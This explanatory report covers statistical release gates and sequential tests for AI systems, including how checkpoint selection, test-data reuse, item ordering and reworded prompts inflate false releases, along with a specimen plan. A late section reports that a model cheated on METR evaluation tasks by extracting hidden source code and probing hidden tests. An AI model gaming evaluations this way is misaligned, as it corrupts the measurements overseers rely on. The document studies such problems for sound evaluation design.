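Training produces many checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model at different stages. A company can put one after another through the gate and release the first that passes. If all of them are unacceptable and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that the company releases one is 64% with twenty checkpoints and 99% with a hundred. Checkpoints from the same training run tend to pass or fail the same tasks, so the real figures may be lower if the company tests them all on the same set of tasks.

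Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Without a correction, the search released one of them 97.5% of the time. Dividing the error limit among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

The company can also keep the limit in two ways that don't require dividing it. It can pick a single candidate using development data and test only that one on fresh data. Or it can fix an order in advance, test the candidates in that order at the full 5% level, and stop at the first one that fails. Under this second plan, the company can release an unacceptable candidate only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes, which has at most a 5% chance. However, one early failure rules out every later candidate, even a good one. Releasing the first candidate that passes does not guarantee the 5% limit, because testing continues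 after each failure.

The data used to choose a candidate can't also provide independent evidence that it is good. In a robotics study, *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), the checkpoint that ranked highest on the tasks used for selection was not the one that ranked highest on a separate set of tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a gate for updates a developer has already selected, finds the most false improvements among updates with small, uncertain gains.

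Reusing test data can lead to the approval of worse models, even when the developer sees only "approved" or "not approved". Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who submits 50 modifications of a model and tests them all on the same 100 cases. The original model was the best possible one, so every modification made it worse. The developer took the input variables unrelated to the outcome one at a time, tried raising and lowering each one's weight in the model, and moved the weight further in the same direction whenever a change was approved. Testing each modification at the 10% significance level led to the approval of at least one worse model in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that a standard measure of accuracy had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025.

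With Feng and colleagues' remedy, the developer still learns only whether each modification passed, but the procedure also corrects for the different directions the search could have taken. Because each test has two possible answers, a sequence of 15 tests could involve any of 32,767 hypotheses. Dividing the error limit equally among them is safe but very strict. In a second simulation, where most modifications were helpful, this method approved only two on average. Feng and colleagues instead reassign an approved modification's share of the error limit to later ones, and some of their procedures also account for the similarity between versions. These procedures approved 4.5 to 5.5 modifications on average.

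The developer in the first simulation deliberately tried to exploit the test set, which most developers don't do. But at least one published pipeline reuses its development data for release decisions. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a pipeline that finds an agent's failures on a set of tasks, builds one new version to correct them, and runs that version on the same tasks to decide whether to promote it. The pipeline uses a separate test set only once, after development ends, so a company that shipped every promoted version would have independent evidence only for the final one.

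### Getting slightly worse with each update

Suppose the first version of an agent fails 10% of the time, and the company allows each update to be up to two percentage points worse than its predecessor. Five updates, each two points worse than the last, could all correctly pass their tests and still bring the failure rate to 20%.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined whether it could affect medical software that its maker updates repeatedly. They measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better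 on the other, with the worse measure alternating from one update to the next. The approval rule required an update to be better than its predecessor on one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

Both measures fell from about 79% to 72% when the rule compared each update only with the last approved version, but stayed at about 78% when the update had to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. Comparing updates only with the original version also worked in this simulation, but not in another, where the software first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better. In that simulation, both measures ended at about 75% when the rule used only the original version, and at 80% when it used every approved version.

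Comparing each update with all earlier versions stops the decline, but a company that makes enough updates will eventually pass a bad one by chance. Feng and colleagues therefore limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. A limit covering the product's whole life would allow a smaller and smaller chance of error in each new test, until even good updates could hardly pass. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every few years, with the automatic rule used for updates in between.

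Their evidence comes from simulations, not from the record of approved medical software. At the release gate, keeping the standard fixed at 20% prevents small allowances from adding up to an unacceptable agent, except through ordinary test errors. An agent's failure rate could still rise from 10% to 15%, and the agent would then pass the 112-trial test 38% of the time.

### Running the easy items first

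Suppose an agent never fails on half the items in a test and fails 40% of the time on the other half. Its average failure rate is 20%, which is unacceptable. If the company runs the easy half first, and that half has at least 25 items, the SPRT will always release the agent at trial 25.

The opposite order, with hard items first, can block acceptable agents. An agent that never fails on the easy half and fails 20% of the time on the hard half has an acceptable average failure rate of 10%. If the test starts with a long run of hard items, it blocks this agent about 95% of the time, just as it would any agent with a 20% failure rate.

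The order of the items doesn't affect a fixed-sample test that runs the whole list. With 56 easy and 56 hard items, the first agent passes the 112-trial test only about 3% of the time. The problem arises because a sequential test can stop before the agent has attempted a representative sample of the items. Anytime-valid tests have the same problem, because their guarantee holds only if the failure rate never falls below 20%, and here it is zero for the first half of the list.

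Drawing each item at random from the whole list removes the problem, but the company also has to enter the results in the order it drew the items. Suppose it starts 100 trials at the same time and updates the ratio as they finish. An agent may finish an easy task in a minute and spend an hour failing a hard one. If every failure takes longer than every pass, an agent with 20 failures and 80 passes will have all its passes recorded first, even though nobody chose that order, and the gate will release it after the first 25.

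These examples show what is possible in principle, but changes in the mix of tests over time are a documented problem. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports 38 runs of a release gate for one application built on a language model. Over those runs, the test suite grew from 59 scenarios to 133 as new ones were added, some of them harder, and the application's success rate fell. The study attributes the fall to the harder tests, not to a worse application. Adding easy tests would have the opposite effect and could make an application look better when it hasn't improved.

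### Counting one task several times

Test writers often reword a prompt to produce more trials. Suppose the company presents each task in five wordings, and the agent either passes all five or fails all five. Five tasks then give 25 trials. An agent that fails 20% of tasks has a 33% chance of passing the first five (0.8^5), in which case the SPRT releases it at trial 25. Some other agents recover from an early failure and are released later, which brings the total false-release rate to about 37%.

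The fixed-sample test does little better. Testing 22 tasks in five wordings each gives 110 trials, and an agent that fails no more than three tasks has at most 15 failures. An agent with a 20% failure rate fails three or fewer tasks 33% of the time.

Different wordings usually produce similar results, not identical ones. If each task has m wordings and the correlation between their results is r, the variance of the total number of failures grows by a factor of

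1 + (m − 1)r.

If each task is tested in five wordings and the results for those wordings have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimated average failure rate is three times what it would be with independent trials, so 112 trials give about as much information about that rate as 37 independent ones. Trials can also be correlated because they share a server fault or because the agent remembers earlier tasks.

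Continuous monitoring with an e-process doesn't help. The agent that treats all five wordings alike is certain to pass the next four once it has passed the first, so a bettor can win on each of those four at odds meant for an agent that fails 20% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to count each task once. The company could draw one of the five wordings at random, or count a task as passed only if the model succeeds on all five. The second option is stricter, so the hypotheses may need different failure rates. *The Frontier Must Grow* counts a family of related items once when its gate compares a new model with the current one.

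These problems can combine. If repeated wordings give each attempt a 37% chance of releasing an unacceptable agent, there is a 90% chance that at least one of five fresh attempts will release it.

### What developers and testers want

Developers have a reason to keep testing when an agent is close to failing and to stop when its results look good. The person making each decision may think it is reasonable because the server was slow, the tasks were odd, or the new checkpoint deserves a chance. *What Broke & Why* recommends fixing the conditions for promotion in advance so that a tired team doesn't ship a version just because the results they happened to see looked good.

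Sometimes the motive is financial. Feng, Emerson and Simon note that drug manufacturers have changed products to extend patents, to sell a supposedly improved version, or to make it harder for competitors to compare their own products with one that keeps changing. They say makers of medical software might do the same.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes declaring each gate before anyone builds the feature it will test, so that whoever improves the system hasn't chosen the target. Wu and colleagues also require that a system that modifies itself be unable to change the software that scores it or the record of how much of the error limit it has used.

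An outside tester can have the opposite motive, to embarrass the company, and can run trials only until the first failure. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 10%, which is acceptable. The tester has a 90% chance of seeing a failure within 22 trials. If the tester reports one failure divided by the number of trials, the reported rate averages 26%, and it is at least 20% in 41% of such audits.

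Stopping at the first failure is the right rule when the claim is that a system never fails. If a company says that its agent never obeys instructions hidden in a web page, one failure disproves the claim and no further trials are needed. Passes can't prove the claim, because even 299 independent trials without a failure only rule out, at the 5% level, failure rates of 1% or more.

In many tests of AI systems, the tester searches for weaknesses, deciding along the way what to try next and when to stop. According to Zhou and colleagues, people who build AI systems often use only 10 to 50 test cases in such a search. Zhou and colleagues distinguish two claims that the search might test: that the system has no serious weakness in any sizeable group of tasks, and that this particular tester will eventually find one. The tester can stop at any time if there is enough evidence of a weakness, but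 they prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully declare a pass before the tester has used all the cases set aside for the search.

A pass also depends on the tester's skill. In simulations, testers with a weak strategy often passed systems that had a serious weakness. Finding no weakness is evidence of general reliability only if the tester would probably have found one had it existed. A developer who can choose the tester therefore has a reason to choose an unskilled one.

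When a release gate tests an average failure rate, it can apply the same standard to a hostile tester as to an eager developer. The tester acts as the bettor on failures and can stop at any time, but needs 10 units to block the release. A failure on the first trial gives them only 2 units, so they can't block it by stopping there.

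## What have studies of sequential tests for AI systems found?

The error rates given so far for the release gate come from calculations that assume the trials behave like independent coin tosses. Several groups have tried sequential tests on real AI systems or on records of their answers. Their findings depend on whether the test was used to decide if one model is better than another, if a system has a weak spot, or if a single answer is ready to hand over.

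### Promoting a robot policy

A robot policy is the model that turns what a robot sees into movements. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* describes software that trains a policy in rounds without a human supervisor. After each round, a gate determines whether the new version replaces the current champion. Each evaluation counts the successes in 100 attempts at ten simulated tasks.

Early in one training campaign, a version succeeded in 63% of its attempts, compared with 55% for the starting version, and became the champion. None of the next 24 rounds produced a better version. But the champion's success rate across 1,200 attempts was only 56.5%, so most of its lead had been luck. If 27 equally good versions are evaluated once each, the highest measured success rate exceeds the true rate by 9.8 points on average.

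The study then simulated 200,000 comparisons of two policies that both succeed 56.5% of the time, so every promotion was a mistake. The tester could look at the results after every 100 attempts, up to 1,200. The last two columns show the results when the new policy is eight percentage points better.

| Rule | False promotions | Improvement detected | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test at every look | 16.1% | – | – |
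| One look, gain of at least 12 points | 4.9% | 31% | 100 |
| One look, gain of at least 1.5 margins of error | 0.2% | – | 100 |
| E-process | 0.3% | 61% | 920 |
| Mixture SPRT | 0.7% | 86% | 700 |

The ordinary test, McNemar's, uses only the attempts on which exactly one of the two policies succeeded. Looking at the results repeatedly raised its error rate to more than three times the intended 5%, slightly below the 19% given for ten looks in the 1969 table. The mixture SPRT, which averages the likelihood ratio over many possible sizes of improvement, did better here than the simpler e-process.

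Both sequential tests detected the improvement more often than the 12-point rule, but they could use up to twelve times as much data. The stricter rule in the third row requires a gain of about 20 points with 100 attempts per policy. By the usual normal approximation, a policy eight points better would pass it only about 5% of the time.

The low error rates of the sequential tests depend on how the tester pairs the attempts. Both policies start each attempt from the same position, so an unusually hard start affects both. When the study simulated random disturbances that affected only one policy, the tests that update after every attempt, including the e-process, made false promotions between 11.8% and 50.5% of the time. If a disturbance lasts for many attempts, these tests count one chance event repeatedly as new evidence, much as happens with repeated wordings of one task at the release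 gate.

A last experiment used 1,600 attempts by eight checkpoints from one training run. The study resampled these results 2,000 times and used each gate to select a checkpoint. The 12-point rule averaged 0.001 false promotions per run, and the e-process averaged 0.067. A run includes several comparisons, so a 5% limit on each one doesn't keep the total for the run under 5%.

The gates also chose badly. The final checkpoint succeeded in 60% of attempts on tasks kept aside for the purpose, while the choices of the e-process averaged 54% and those of the 12-point rule averaged 50%. A gate that rarely promotes anything makes few false promotions, but it also misses real improvements. (This training run suited the simple policy of taking the last checkpoint, because its best version came at the end. A run that got worse late on would probably have favoured the gates.)

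### Comparing two models with fewer trials

Comparing two agents takes more trials than testing one against a fixed standard, because both failure rates are unknown. The release gate's fixed-sample test needs 112 trials. With the same error limits, a fixed-sample comparison needs about 215 trials of each agent to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 20% one.

Robot researchers can rarely run many trials, because someone has to reset the scene after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at between 10 and 60. It presents a sequential test called STEP, whose null hypothesis is that the new policy is no better than the old one. The evaluator chooses alpha and a maximum number of trials beforehand, then runs the two policies in pairs and checks after each pair whether to stop.

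STEP computes in advance the set of success counts that justify stopping at each trial number. It makes each set as large as possible while keeping the cumulative chance of a false verdict below the amount allowed by that point. This is alpha spending with a look at the data after every pair of trials. The limit has to hold for every success rate that two equally good policies might share, so Snyder and colleagues check it over a grid of rates. For some counts, the rule stops with a probability below one, which makes the best set easier to compute.

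In simulations and experiments with real robots, STEP needed up to 40% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests, with the same error limit and comparable power. The reduction was greatest when the policies were hard to tell apart. In a comparison over several tasks, STEP needed more than 200 fewer simulated trials. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum number of trials, the test ends without a decision.

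Like the release gate, STEP places the burden of proof on the new system. In the SPRT example in AgentAssay, a framework for testing AI agents, the null hypothesis is instead that the agent is acceptable. The example's expected sample sizes of 52 and 34 trials need recomputing, because Wald's formulas give about 54 under both hypotheses.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models, usually have a fixed size too. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's thresholds to 206 models that answer questions about images. They replayed the models' recorded answers in batches to simulate an evaluation in progress.

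One study compared 1,000 pairs of models drawn from the top 50, stopping each comparison as soon as the difference was significant. When the true gap was more than two points, this usually avoided running at least 60% of the examples. About a quarter of the pairs remained undecided after the whole benchmark, typically those less than 1.2 points apart. Allowing the test to declare two models equivalent if they were within two points settled many of these close cases early.

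One study also tested a stopping rule closer to a release decision. In this scenario, a company will replace its current model only if the new one is at least two points better, so testing stops when that is established or looks unlikely. Over 100 random pairs from the top 15 models, testing under this rule used 63% of the examples on average.

An evaluator who wants only a score can stop when the estimate is precise enough. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.5 points required about 20% of the examples. Going from 8,000 examples to all 14,400 narrowed the interval only slightly, from 2.9 points wide to 2.7. The overall score gives each dataset in the benchmark equal weight, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the smallest datasets, and extra examples from the large ones barely reduce it.

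Arviv and colleagues report that their sequential test could separate 76% of the pairs of models, compared with only 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. This comparison favours the sequential test, which could use up to 14,400 examples. They didn't measure how often the test declares a difference between equally good models, or correct for the number of pairs. If all the models were equally good, a 5% error rate would produce about 50 false differences in 1,000 comparisons.

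One paper states that a user can stop for any reason without losing the statistical guarantee. This is true of a user who gives up without a verdict, but Pocock's threshold covers only the number of looks fixed at the start, a limit the paper lists among its assumptions. A user who continues past the last planned look loses the guarantee.

### Judging an update with few human labels

For many tasks, running a model is cheap but paying experts to mark its answers is expensive. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou and colleagues present SOLD, a method for deciding whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or left it unchanged within a tolerance such as five percentage points. Experts label one prompt at a time until the evidence is strong enough to decide.

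Each prompt scores +1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. Prompts on which both versions give the same answer score 0 and need no label.

SOLD also uses a second language model as a judge. The judge estimates the score of every prompt, and human labels correct its errors. Four bettors then run at once. One bets against the claim that the change is at most +5 points, and if it wins, the verdict is "improved". Another bets against the claim that the change is at least −5 points, and if it wins, the verdict is "worsened". The verdict is "unchanged" if the other two rule out both a change of +5 points or more and a change of −5 points or less.

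Each bettor needs 40 units to win, twice the usual 20. Whatever the true change is, the verdict can be wrong only if one of two particular bettors wins against a true hypothesis. Each of those two has at most a 2.5% chance of winning, so the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 5%.

The judge's confidence also affects which prompts the experts label. The standard approach, Neyman allocation, concentrates on prompts about which the judge is unsure, because this gives the most precise estimate from a fixed number of labels. But it can work badly with betting. If the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answers a certain prompt correctly, Neyman allocation draws that prompt about a sixth as often as one on which the judge is undecided between the two versions. Rarely drawn prompts must be given more weight to keep the estimate unbiased, so the bettor's loss would be very large if the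 judge turned out to be wrong about one. The bettor therefore has to keep every stake small, even if no such error ever occurs. SOLD has the experts label each prompt at a rate at least proportional to how far its score could fall below the judge's prediction.

In simulations with 3,000 prompts, SOLD needed 23 to 159 labels when the two versions gave different answers on 15% of the prompts, and 128 to 1,535 when the wording of their answers differed on every prompt. Choosing prompts at random without a judge took 2.45 times as many labels on average, and Neyman allocation took 6.49 times as many. Under Neyman allocation a better judge even made things worse, since the experts had to label more prompts with a judge that was right 99.9% of the time than with one that was right 93.3% of the time.

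Zhou and colleagues then replayed real updates whose correct labels were already known. Random selection without a judge needed 2.4 times as many labels as SOLD on a collection of general-knowledge questions, and 5.4 times as many on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. None of the 28,800 runs across the various methods gave a wrong verdict. In simulations where the true change was exactly at the tolerance, SOLD gave only one wrong verdict in 5,000 runs, mainly because most of those runs ended with every prompt that could matter labelled.

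The savings on the exam came from a very good judge, Claude Opus 5.5. The models under test were versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When one version was right and the other wrong, the judge favoured the right one about 98% of the time. A company with a new frontier model may have no judge better than the model itself. Zhou and colleagues cite a result by Dorner and colleagues that this kind of correction saves at most half the labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model. That result is for a fixed number of labels, but it is a reason not to expect fivefold savings with frontier models.

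The guarantee also covers only the prompts on the list, which may not represent what customers ask.

Other researchers have studied related decisions. DISCERN, published by Balachandran in 2026, tests whether an update makes a model worse by more than a tolerance. If it uses a judge, it does so only to choose what to label, not to improve the estimate. DISCERN needed 2.6 to 6.7 times as many labels as SOLD in comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, though they developed SOLD themselves. They also mention 2026 papers by Mondal and colleagues, who test a new model's risk on its own rather than its change from the old model's, and by Ao and colleagues, who look for the best of several models.

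### Searching for a weak spot

The previous section described two claims that a search for failures can test. They come from *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, by a different group, also Zhou and colleagues. The paper treats the claims as opposed null hypotheses. The model's null hypothesis is that the system's average score is at or above a threshold on every group that makes up at least a certain share of all tasks (5% in the paper's experiments). The auditor's null hypothesis is that, by the time the search budget runs out, the tester will have found failing groups and will keep drawing cases from them.

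A bettor plays against each of two claims. Failures in the groups the tester chooses are evidence against the model's null hypothesis, and successes after the budget ends are evidence against the auditor's. At most one claim can be true, so each test can use the full 5% limit without raising the overall error rate above 5%.

Zhou and colleagues tried sequential testing on science exam questions, after deliberately making an AI system worse at chemistry. A tester who knew where the weakness was needed about 15 to 25 observations to confirm it. Testers without that knowledge trained a model to predict the scores, updated it after every label, and sampled where it predicted the worst results. They did best with an e-process that estimates the failure rate as data arrive and divides its initial wealth among many possible starting times. Some of that wealth has not yet been bet when the tester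 finds the weakness, so the early samples that missed it reduce the evidence less.

Zhou and colleagues' second experiment tested a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. They set the threshold at 83%, so the model would pass on average but fail in its weakest categories. The automated tester wasn't given the categories, but it learned from the text of the queries to concentrate on the weak ones.

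Studies report that an audit can sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. By a rough calculation, a bettor who starts with a category where agreement is 58%, and stakes the right amount, needs about 17 observations on average to reject the hypothesis that agreement is at least 83%. If agreement in the category is 80%, the bettor needs nearly 1,000. A small audit can therefore reveal a large weakness if the tester quickly finds the category where it occurs.

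A pass shows much less, because a weak tester can miss a real failure. In the chemistry experiment, the weak testers were those who followed a fixed sampling plan. Better testers needed more observations to pass a sound system, because they kept finding its hardest cases.

Zhou and colleagues prove that passing the audit implies general robustness if the tester is certain to close in on a failing group whenever one exists, but this result holds only as the testing budget grows without limit. Even then, it doesn't cover groups smaller than the chosen size, so a system that fails badly on 1% of tasks could pass an audit that looks only for groups of 5% or more.

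### Releasing a single answer

A coding agent typically writes a program, tests it and revises it, deciding after each attempt whether to hand the program over or continue. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) treats this decision as a sequential test. Each decision concerns one answer, usually from a system that is already in use, so a low error rate in these decisions is little evidence of whether the company should have released the system.

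The null hypothesis is that the agent can't solve the task, and a false release means giving the user any program for such a task. If the false release rate is limited to 5%, the agent answers at most 5% of the tasks it can't solve. The share of its answers that are for these tasks also depends on how often users bring them. Suppose the agent answers 75% of the tasks it can solve. Then at most about 6% of its answers are for tasks it can't solve if those make up half of all tasks, but the share could be as high as 38% if they make up nine in ten.

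The method adds a layer of software, called a wrapper, around the agent without changing the agent. It starts with a pool of incorrect programs that still did well on the tests the agent can see. A new program's p-value is roughly the share of this pool that scored at least as well. The wrapper converts each p-value into a bet and releases the program when the accumulated wealth reaches 1/alpha.

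Cho and Sun tested the wrapper with a small coding model that made ten attempts at each of 178 basic Python problems. The agent could see the results of 30 tests, and another 70 hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. The model produced at least one correct program for 148 of the problems and none for the other 30.

| Stopping rule | Released, 30 unsolved tasks | Released, 148 solved tasks |
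|---|---|---|
| Model seems confident | 77% | 78% |
| Test score is high and stable | 23% | 93% |
| First p-value of 20% or less | 7% | 99% |
| First p-value of 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Wrapper, 20% limit | 3% | 80% |
| Wrapper, 10% limit | 0% | 77% |
| Wrapper, 5% limit | 0% | 74% |

Waiting for one small p-value fails at the 10% level because 24 of the 170 wrong programs in the pool passed all 30 visible tests, so even a perfect score has a p-value of 14.6%. The wrapper can combine the evidence from several good attempts. In one task, the agent's program was correct from the second attempt, and each perfect score multiplied the wealth by about 1.56. The wealth passed 10, the threshold for a 10% limit, at the seventh attempt.

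These results are encouraging, but they don't confirm that the true false release rate is within the 5% limit. Zero false releases in 30 tasks rules out only true rates above 9.5%, at the 5% significance level.

The limit also depends on the assumption that, whatever has happened so far, a new program for an unsolvable task is no more likely to get a high score than a random draw from the pool. One of Cho and Sun's own examples seems to break this assumption. On a pattern-matching task, all ten programs the model wrote were wrong, but each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Each attempt multiplied the wealth by about 1.19, and the wealth had reached 5.5 when the attempts ran out.

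Cho and Sun present this as a case where the wrapper correctly held back, but the cap of ten attempts prevented a release at the 10% limit. The wealth was still growing, and at the same pace it would have passed 10, the threshold for that limit, at the fourteenth attempt. It had already passed 5, the threshold for a 20% limit, at the tenth. The only false release in the table at the 20% limit also came at the tenth attempt, so it was evidently this task. The agent had repeated one mistake, and the wrapper counted it as new evidence each time. Cho and Sun prove that small violations of their assumption can compound with every attempt, so anyone who uses the wrapper should treat the cap as part of the safeguard.

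### Bayesian stopping and rare successes

An evaluator can also stop on a Bayesian criterion, for example when the posterior distribution of a success rate is narrow enough. Suppose the evaluator starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and stops when the central 95% of the posterior is less than ten percentage points wide. This takes about 380 trials for a model that succeeds about half the time, and 34 for a model that never succeeds.

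This is an efficient way to measure ordinary performance, but it is less suitable when even a low success rate matters, such as when the task is breaking into a computer. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 50% chance of failing all 34 trials, but if someone let it try 100 times, it would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

After 34 failures, the central 95% of the posterior runs from 0.07% to 10%, which includes the true rate. But a reader might see "0 out of 34" and conclude that the model can't do the task. With so little data, the answer also depends heavily on the prior. The probability that the success rate is above 1% is 70% with the flat prior, but 41% with Jeffreys' prior. An evaluator who wants to rule out a rate of 1% should make that the stopping criterion, which requires 299 trials without a success, as in the previous section.

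Stopping when the posterior is narrow doesn't limit the probability of a wrong verdict at any particular success rate. Stopping when the probability of a hypothesis crosses a threshold doesn't either, as the release gate with a flat prior showed earlier. A Bayesian evaluator who needs a limit can find a strict enough threshold by simulation, but then has to fix the rule in advance. SOLD and the wrapper by Cho and Sun limit this probability without the simulation, as long as their assumptions hold.

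### Simulation, replay and live use

In most of these studies, the researchers either simulated results or took a complete set of real ones and worked out where the sequential test would have stopped, so nobody acted on the test's result.

| Study | What the tests ran on |
|---|---|
| *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* | Artificial results, and resampled results from a robot simulator |
| Snyder and colleagues | Artificial results, a robot simulator and real robots |
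| Arviv and colleagues | Recorded answers from a public leaderboard |
| Zhou and colleagues (updates) | Artificial results, and recorded answers with known labels |
| Zhou and colleagues (audits) | Exam questions with artificial errors, and clinical notes with existing labels |
| Cho and Sun | New programs from a coding model, with all ten attempts completed |

Replaying complete data lets researchers check each early verdict against the full results, but it leaves out most of the problems described in the previous section. Recorded answers don't arrive late, and nobody rescores them because a launch depends on the outcome. The robot-training campaign was live, but its gate at the time checked each new version's results only once and promoted the version if it had gained eight points. The version that reached 63% had gained exactly eight points, with a p-value of about 25%.

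None of these studies covers a decision on whether to release a frontier model. The coding model has 7 billion parameters, and some of the updates are between models from 2023. Claude Opus 5.5, the most capable model in any of the studies, only judged other models' answers. Companies may use sequential tests for release decisions without publishing the results, but these studies provide no evidence either way.

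## What should the plan for a release gate state, and how can outsiders check it?

The company in the running example could fit the plan for its gate on a page or two. The sample plan here is invented, and another company would choose different numbers. The plan uses the likelihood ratio from the SPRT, with boundaries that allow for one retest.

### A specimen plan

1. System. The test covers version 3.2 of the agent, including its model, instructions, tools and settings. The company publishes a hash of these files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Any alteration ends the attempt.
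2. Hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the agent fails at least 20% of the tasks described in clause 5. The alternative is that it fails 10% or less.
3. Error rates. Over all attempts under this plan, the chance of releasing an unacceptable version is at most 5%. In each attempt, the chance of blocking an acceptable version is at most 10%.
4. Boundaries. The ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 1.125 and each failure by 0.5. The company releases the agent if the ratio reaches 40 and blocks it if the ratio falls to 0.05.
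5. Tasks. An outside tester holds two lists of 2,000 tasks, both sampled at random from last year's customer requests. Each attempt uses one list. The tester draws every task at random from the whole list, returns it to the list after use, and enters the results in the order of the draw.
6. Scoring. A run passes if the finished work meets the written criteria for that task within one hour. Running out of time is a failure, and so is getting the answer by tampering with the test. Two reviewers who don't know the current ratio settle doubtful cases. If they disagree, the run is a failure.
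7. Invalid runs. A run is void only if the test equipment broke down for a reason that the agent didn't cause. The reviewers decide this from the machine's logs, without looking at the agent's work. The tester then repeats the same task. A second breakdown on that task, or a doubtful cause, counts as a failure.
8. Maximum. If the ratio has reached neither boundary after 300 trials, the company blocks the agent.
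9. Retests. After a block, the company may test one changed version on the unused list. The ratio starts again at 1 and the same rules apply. Each attempt has a false-release limit of 2.5%, and an interrupted attempt counts as an attempt.
10. New hazards. The company or the tester may block the agent at any time because of a danger that this test doesn't measure, and must record the reason. Nobody may release it early.

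The release boundary of 40 is 1/0.025, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false release to 2.5% in each attempt and 5% across both. At the lower boundary, a bettor on failures holds 20 units. An agent with a 10% failure rate reaches this boundary at most 5% of the time. It also has a 3.8% chance of having too many failures for a release at trial 300, so its total chance of a block under clauses 4 and 8 is at most 8.8%.

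Allowing a retest makes the first attempt longer. An agent that never fails now needs 32 trials instead of 25. By Wald's approximation with an allowance for overshoot, the test averages about 95 trials for an agent with a 10% failure rate, compared with 69 for the SPRT that used the whole 5% at once. For an agent with a 20% failure rate, it averages about 70 trials, compared with 51.

### The plan in use

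An invented log shows what the less obvious clauses are for.

| Trial | Failures so far | Ratio | Event | Action under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 9.8 | The sales director asks for a release | Continue |
| 41 | 4 | 4.9 | The server crashes; its logs show that the agent had filled the disk | Score a failure |
| 52 | 4 | 17.8 | The agent has passed eleven times in a row | Continue |
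| 87 | 11 | 3.8 | A power cut stops the run; the agent passes when the tester repeats the task | Score a pass |
| 184 | 31 | 0.03 | The ratio crosses the lower boundary | Block |
| – | – | – | The project leader asks for 50 more trials | Refuse |

If the reviewers had voided trial 41 because of the server crash and the agent had passed on a second try, the ratio at trial 52 would have been 40.1 and the company would have released the agent. That would probably have been a mistake, since the agent in fact failed 27 of the next 132 tasks, just over 20%. It could have happened without anyone lying, because a server crash sounds like an equipment problem and a team that wanted to launch might not have looked for the cause.

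The 50 more trials that the project leader requested can't lead to a release if the old results still count. The agent has failed only 16.8% of its tasks so far, which is below the unacceptable rate, but even 50 straight passes would raise the ratio only to about 11. The extra trials could help only if the company discarded the first 184, which would make this a new attempt. Clause 9 allows a new attempt only with a changed agent, new tasks and the other half of the error limit.

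### Scoring rules and a time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

A measurement published in June 2026 shows how much can depend on clause 6. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon (METR, 2026). The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

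The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
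|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The differences come from the scoring, so they would remain even with a perfect stopping rule. An evaluator who chose the scoring after seeing these numbers could pick almost any conclusion.

A scoring rule fixed in advance prevents people from choosing the answer they like, but it can't supply information that the test didn't collect. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and counting them as successes gave a figure far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably.

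Which rule is cautious also depends on what the test is for. At the release gate, counting cheating as failure makes a release harder, but in a test for a dangerous capability it makes the model look weaker and may make a release easier. The plan for such a test could require the model to stay below the danger threshold whether cheating counts as failure or success.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety, finds that the choice of scoring method can create an apparent effect or reverse it. The paper also calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

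### How outsiders can check

A reader who has the specimen plan and the full list of results can check the arithmetic with a calculator. 153 passes and 31 failures give 1.125^153 × 0.5^31, or 0.03. It is harder to check that the company wrote the plan before collecting the results and that the list is complete.

The usual solution is to deposit the plan with a registry that records the date. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to register the hypotheses, methods and decision criteria publicly before the run, and to say which deviations they allow.

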